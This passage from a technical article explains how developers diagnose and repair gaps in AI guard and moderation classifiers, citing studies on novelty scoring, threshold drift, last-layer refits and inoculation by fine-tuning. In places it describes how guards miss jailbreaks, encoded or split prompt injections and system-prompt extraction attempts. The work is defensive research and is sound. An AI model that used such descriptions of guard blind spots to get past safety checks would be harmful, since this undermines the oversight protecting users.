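The system also scores each training message against the others and sets its threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it. About 10,000 of every million ordinary messages should then exceed it too. Sangfor therefore groups the unusual messages by similarity, and the security team reviews only groups of at least 30. After each patch, the system recalculates the threshold so that topics it has learned no longer count as new.

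The score measures distance from the training data, not whether the guard is wrong. A new but harmless topic can score as high as a new threat, so a person has to decide which it is. An attack that only a few people use may never form a group of 30. Once the training data include gambling, a new kind of gambling request may score low even if the guard misclassifies it. Ming and colleagues do not say how many of the 15 threats the score was the first to detect.

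Automatic updates have a similar weakness. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that detects unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. In the developers' tests, it adapted to new jailbreaks in a median of two update steps and kept an F1 of 85% on familiar prompts. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged the territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice as unfamiliar, because both read like ordinary text. The guard therefore never trained on them, and its final F1 on territorial claims was 18.80.

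*GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) updates collections of known attacks instead of retraining a model. It searches for new datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as once a week. This can spread knowledge of an attack quickly, but only after someone publishes it.

Piet and colleagues detected attacks by their effects. When a prompt draws a harmful response, their monitor replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt makes a language model answer those too. The monitor caught 51% and 79% of attacks from the two automated families, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. It did worse than the detector on familiar attacks, and it can't detect an attack until the prompt has drawn a harmful response.

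Other developers pay people to find failures first. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a general method of bypassing its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also warns that some attacks will probably get around this kind of patch entirely and require a different defence.

Peng and colleagues point out that patching works best when each failure does little harm, because the developer can then learn from the first few. For example, a forum can delete threats that its filter missed. But if a single harmful answer could help someone cause a disaster, a patch afterward would come too late.

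## How can a developer tell a coverage gap from other faults, and test the repair?

A patch like Sangfor's helps only if missing data caused the failure. A filter can also miss threats because it never receives them, or because its threshold or the labels are wrong. Checking for these faults first can avoid the expense of generating thousands of examples that won't help. It also helps to check that the failure is a pattern rather than one odd message. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small language models in production. Before retraining, the system confirms that a weakness is systematic and generates more failing examples of the same kind.

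### Faults that new data will not fix

The easiest check is to look at what the classifier received. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that read only text, attached to systems that also accept other kinds of input. When the content arrived outside the text, these guards gave the same answer to harmful and harmless requests. A developer who counted only the missed attacks would have called the guards inaccurate, but no amount of training could have helped. Sending harmless inputs along the same route exposes the problem, because a classifier that receives the content should treat at least some of them differently from harmful ones. Length limits can have a similar effect, since a classifier that reads only the first 256 tokens of a message can't detect a threat in the 300th.

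A badly set threshold is nearly as easy to find. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model without changing the probe or its threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC, which depends only on how the probe ranks harmful prompts against harmless ones, changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but a larger share of harmless prompts exceeds the threshold. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts returned the rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without any new labels.

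When a classifier misses one kind of message, the developer can compute the AUC for those messages against ordinary harmless ones. If the AUC is close to 1, moving the threshold may be enough. If it is close to 0.5, no threshold will separate the two groups.

Developers need to check labels in the test data as well as the training data. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, found a test that labelled "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates. A model that distinguished these questions correctly would have failed that test. Annotators should therefore relabel the failing examples without seeing the model's answers.

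The training procedure can also be at fault. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports a failure that came from how the developers had constructed the training objective, although the benchmark's name suggested a lack of data.

### Counting the training examples

If none of those explanations holds, the developer can count the training examples that resemble the failure. This takes minutes when the data has attribute labels. Yang and colleagues report that the smallest combination of label and attribute has 506 training images in CheXpert and none in NICO++. They give no such figure for Living17 or ImageNetBG, which lack attribute labels. Most moderation data lacks them too.

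A language model can supply the missing labels. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026), from Microsoft, breaks a goal into small subgoals and has a language model score every training example on each one. If every example scores low on a subgoal, that subgoal is probably a gap. In a test on summarising financial text, filtering the data by these scores raised the average quality rating from 3.77 to 4.12 out of 5, and adding generated examples for the subgoals raised it to 4.20. Most of the gain came from removing poor examples, so the test is better evidence for the scoring than for the gap-filling.

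Reading a random sample is a weak way to show that a kind of example is missing from the data. If 300 random messages include no veiled threats, the true share could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. In a set of 100,000 messages, that would be 1,000 examples, enough for reweighting to use.

The alternative is to search by distance, as Sangfor's novelty score does, and retrieve the training messages whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them) are nearest to each failure. A large distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar. A small one is harder to interpret, for at least three reasons:

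- The nearest messages may share the topic but have the opposite label. A threat that mentions someone's address can lie close to hundreds of harmless messages about deliveries.
- Similarity partly reflects where a text came from. Fomin found that two prompts from the same dataset had an average similarity of 0.635, compared with 0.545 for prompts from different datasets. An attack in the style of a familiar source can therefore look well covered.
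- One embedding for a whole input can lose details. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) studied whether image models record which attribute belongs to which object. This information was still available in the features of small patches of an image, but became hard to recover from a single list for the whole image. A red cube beside a blue ball could then be close to a blue cube beside a red ball.

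So the developer should read the nearest examples and their labels, and not just record the distance.

### Refitting the last layer as a test

Last-layer retraining can diagnose a fault as well as repair it. The developer refits the final layer on a few dozen examples of the failing kind and of harmless messages that resemble them, then tests it on other examples of both. If the refitted layer tells them apart, the features already contained the distinction and the old final layer was using it incorrectly.

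*Sophon* (2026) applied this reasoning to models that answer questions about pictures and often got spatial directions wrong. Linear classifiers trained on the frozen image features identified the direction 83% to 85% of the time, so the features contained the information, but the models failed to use it in their answers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) used the same method for charts, and tested its classifiers on coordinate combinations missing from the classifiers' training data.

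Separate test examples are very important here because a linear layer on 4,096 features can fit almost any labelling of 60 messages, even a random one. A perfect fit to the new examples therefore doesn't show that the repair worked.

A poor result is weaker evidence than a good one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a poor result from averaged features does not show that the information is missing from the individual features. The developer should try another layer, or features for individual tokens, before concluding that the representation lacks the distinction.

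It also matters which model supplies the features. Luz de Araujo and Roth fitted a final layer for question answering on BERT's frozen features. The answers matched exactly 16.6% of the time when BERT had not been fine-tuned for the task, and 84.1% when it had. A developer who tests the base model instead of the deployed classifier could easily conclude that a feature is missing when it isn't.

Some guard models use this kind of refit for updates. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) freezes a fine-tuned language model and trains a small separate classifier on its features for each area of risk, so adding an area leaves the others unchanged.

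### Inoculation by fine-tuning

If the refit fails or is inconclusive, the next step is to train the whole network on a little new data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced this method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why a model fails on a "challenge" dataset built to expose weaknesses. They continued training an already trained model on a small number of challenge examples, then tested it on both the original and the challenge data.

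| Outcome | Challenge score | Original score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises to about the original level | Stays high | The original data lacked variety |
| 2 | Stays low | Stays high | This kind of model cannot easily learn the task |
| 3 | Rises or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, or one has its own shortcuts |

All three outcomes occurred with models trained on MultiNLI. Some challenge pairs had a pointless phrase such as "and false is not true" at the end of the second sentence. Fine-tuning a model called ESIM on only 100 such pairs, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, closed over 90% of the gap. Spelling errors led to the second outcome, with fine-tuning closing little of the gap even in a version of ESIM that read individual letters. These were small models from before BERT, so a current pretrained model might well learn from the same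 misspellings.

The third outcome came from a set of arithmetic problems. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, which seems too good for a model thought to be unable to reason about numbers. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80% of the questions. 35% of the questions contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. The model had probably learned the rules rather than the arithmetic. Its score on the original data also fell substantially. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reported a similar result for questions about tables, where fine-tuning on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on the difficult altered questions but worsened them on the original ones.

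The method fails if nearly all the new examples have the same label, because the model can simply learn to give that label. This is a danger in moderation, where the examples people collect are the threats the filter missed.

*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) refined the method for question answering. The similarly named technique in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) instead aims to suppress unwanted traits by eliciting them during training.

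### Twenty-four examples and their cost

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) follows the same logic without using the name. It describes a classifier trained to recognise prompts that try to override an application's instructions. The training data included no attacks that were encoded or split into pieces. On a test of these two types and ordinary harmless prompts, the classifier's accuracy was 66.7%. Adding 24 examples of the missing types to the training data raised it to 96.5%. In separate tests with those types still missing, training on all of the original data instead of a quarter of it made no clear difference (75.5% versus 76.2%), and neither did changing the size of the model.

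This looks like the first outcome, and the gain also held for attacks built from templates that were absent from the 24 examples. But all 24 were attacks, and the test's harmless prompts included none in encoded or split form. Akhi therefore wrote new prompts of both kinds, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones for each. For encoded prompts, the results were:

| | Encoded attacks flagged | Harmless encoded prompts flagged |
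|---|---|---|
| Without the 24 examples | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| With the 24 examples | 96.0% | 90.7% |

The difference between the two columns shrank from 15 points to five. The classifier had learned to flag encoding and had become slightly worse at telling an encoded attack from an encoded harmless prompt. One published detector in the comparison caught every encoded attack in the main test but flagged 88% of the harmless encoded prompts here. A test of a patch therefore needs harmless inputs in the same unusual form as the attacks.

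### Withholding whole types

A random sample of the new examples is too easy a test for a patch. With a random split of the original training data, Akhi's classifier scored 100%, but 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When three types of attack were withheld from training, it scored 75.5%. To check whether a patch covers more than its own examples, a developer should sort the examples into types, leave some types out of training, and test on those.

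*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible for hate speech. Its 3,728 short test cases cover 29 functions, grouped into 11 classes. The functions include recognising hate phrased as a question and not reacting to someone who quotes hate to condemn it. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on one of two collections of labelled tweets, then on part of HateCheck, leaving out one function, one targeted group or one class at a time. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the extra training had no real effect.

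| Test data | Effect of training on HateCheck | p, first tweet collection | p, second tweet collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, nothing withheld | Better | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Withheld targeted groups | Better | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Withheld functions | Better | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Withheld classes | No significant change | 0.723 | 0.174 |
| Ordinary tweets from the same collection | Worse | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

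The model could learn about one function from another in the same class. For example, when "hate expressed by negating something positive" was withheld, the model still trained on harmless sentences that negate something hateful. When the whole class was withheld, training on the other ten classes did not measurably help.

The extra training made the model worse at classifying ordinary tweets because every HateCheck case with unusual spelling is hateful. For example, one tweet asked for a scholarship with spaces between the letters. The model put the probability that this tweet was harmless at 98% before the extra training and 1% afterwards.

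Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) extended the test to three other tasks and this time mixed the test cases with the original training data. Their scores combine the share of test cases passed with performance on ordinary data.

| Task | No test cases in training | Same functions in training | Function withheld | Class withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Paraphrases | 74.7 | 94.0 | 77.9 | 72.6 |
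| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

For withheld functions, scores rose 18 points on sentiment and three on paraphrases, and fell slightly on reading comprehension. A developer who looked only at the third column would expect a gain of about 20 points on every task. Mixing in the original data was still worthwhile, because exact answers on the ordinary reading task fell from 84.6% to 3.8% when the second stage of training used only the test cases.

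Types withheld from training are not always harder to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) withheld each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false alarms. The four families all aim to extract an application's hidden instructions, so they may have much in common. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as those in training, so anything peculiar to that pool would have helped the detector recognize them.

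### One complaint, from report to repair

The numbers in this example are invented. The forum's filter is a pretrained language model fine-tuned on 100,000 messages, and it flags 1% of harmless ones. Moderators collect 140 threats that contain no violent words but mention where the target lives or goes, such as "You walk home past the school at four". The filter misses 120 of them.

**Input.** The logs show that 20 of the missed threats were screenshots, so the filter received no text from them. The forum needs text recognition to catch these, rather than more training.

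To check the labels, two moderators relabel the other 120 messages, mixed in with harmless ones. They agree that ten are complaints about late deliveries, and the filter had passed all ten. That leaves 110 threats, of which the filter missed 90.

Moving the threshold is not a reasonable repair, because the filter would have to flag 12% of harmless messages to catch half of the 110.

The developer searches the training data for addresses, times and routes and counts 800 messages, all of them harmless. The missed threats are closer to the training data than most new messages are, but their nearest neighbours are about parcels and lifts home. The topic is common in the data, but no message about it is labelled a threat. There are therefore no threats of this kind to reweight, and extra weight on the 800 messages would strengthen the filter's tendency to treat addresses as harmless. If the search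 had found 150 such threats, reweighting would have been the natural first step.

The developer collects harmless messages with personal details like those in the threats, then fits a new final layer on 30 of these messages and 30 of the threats. On another 30 of each, the new layer classifies 51 of the 60 correctly, compared with 33 for the old layer, so the features contain much of the information needed to tell the two apart.

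The developer retrains the filter on the original data plus 60 threats and 60 harmless counterparts. The filter now catches 38 of the remaining 50 threats and flags 4 of 50 new harmless counterparts, while its score on ordinary messages stays the same. This is the first of the three outcomes, so the old training data was at fault.

The moderators sort the 110 threats into four types. The developer trains on three types at a time, with harmless counterparts, and tests on the withheld fourth.

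| Type withheld | Caught by the old filter | Caught after training on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Home or route | 6 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| Workplace | 5 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Family members | 7 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| Spread over several messages | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

For the first three types, the developer chooses new data, since even a few dozen examples transfer from one type to another. For the fourth, the developer has to change the model so that it also receives earlier messages. The filter currently reads one message at a time, and each part of such a threat is harmless by itself, so more labelled examples would only add the same text with conflicting labels. Reweighting can't repair any of the four while the new threats are absent from the training set. Once they are added, they will still be rare, so extra weight on them is worth trying.
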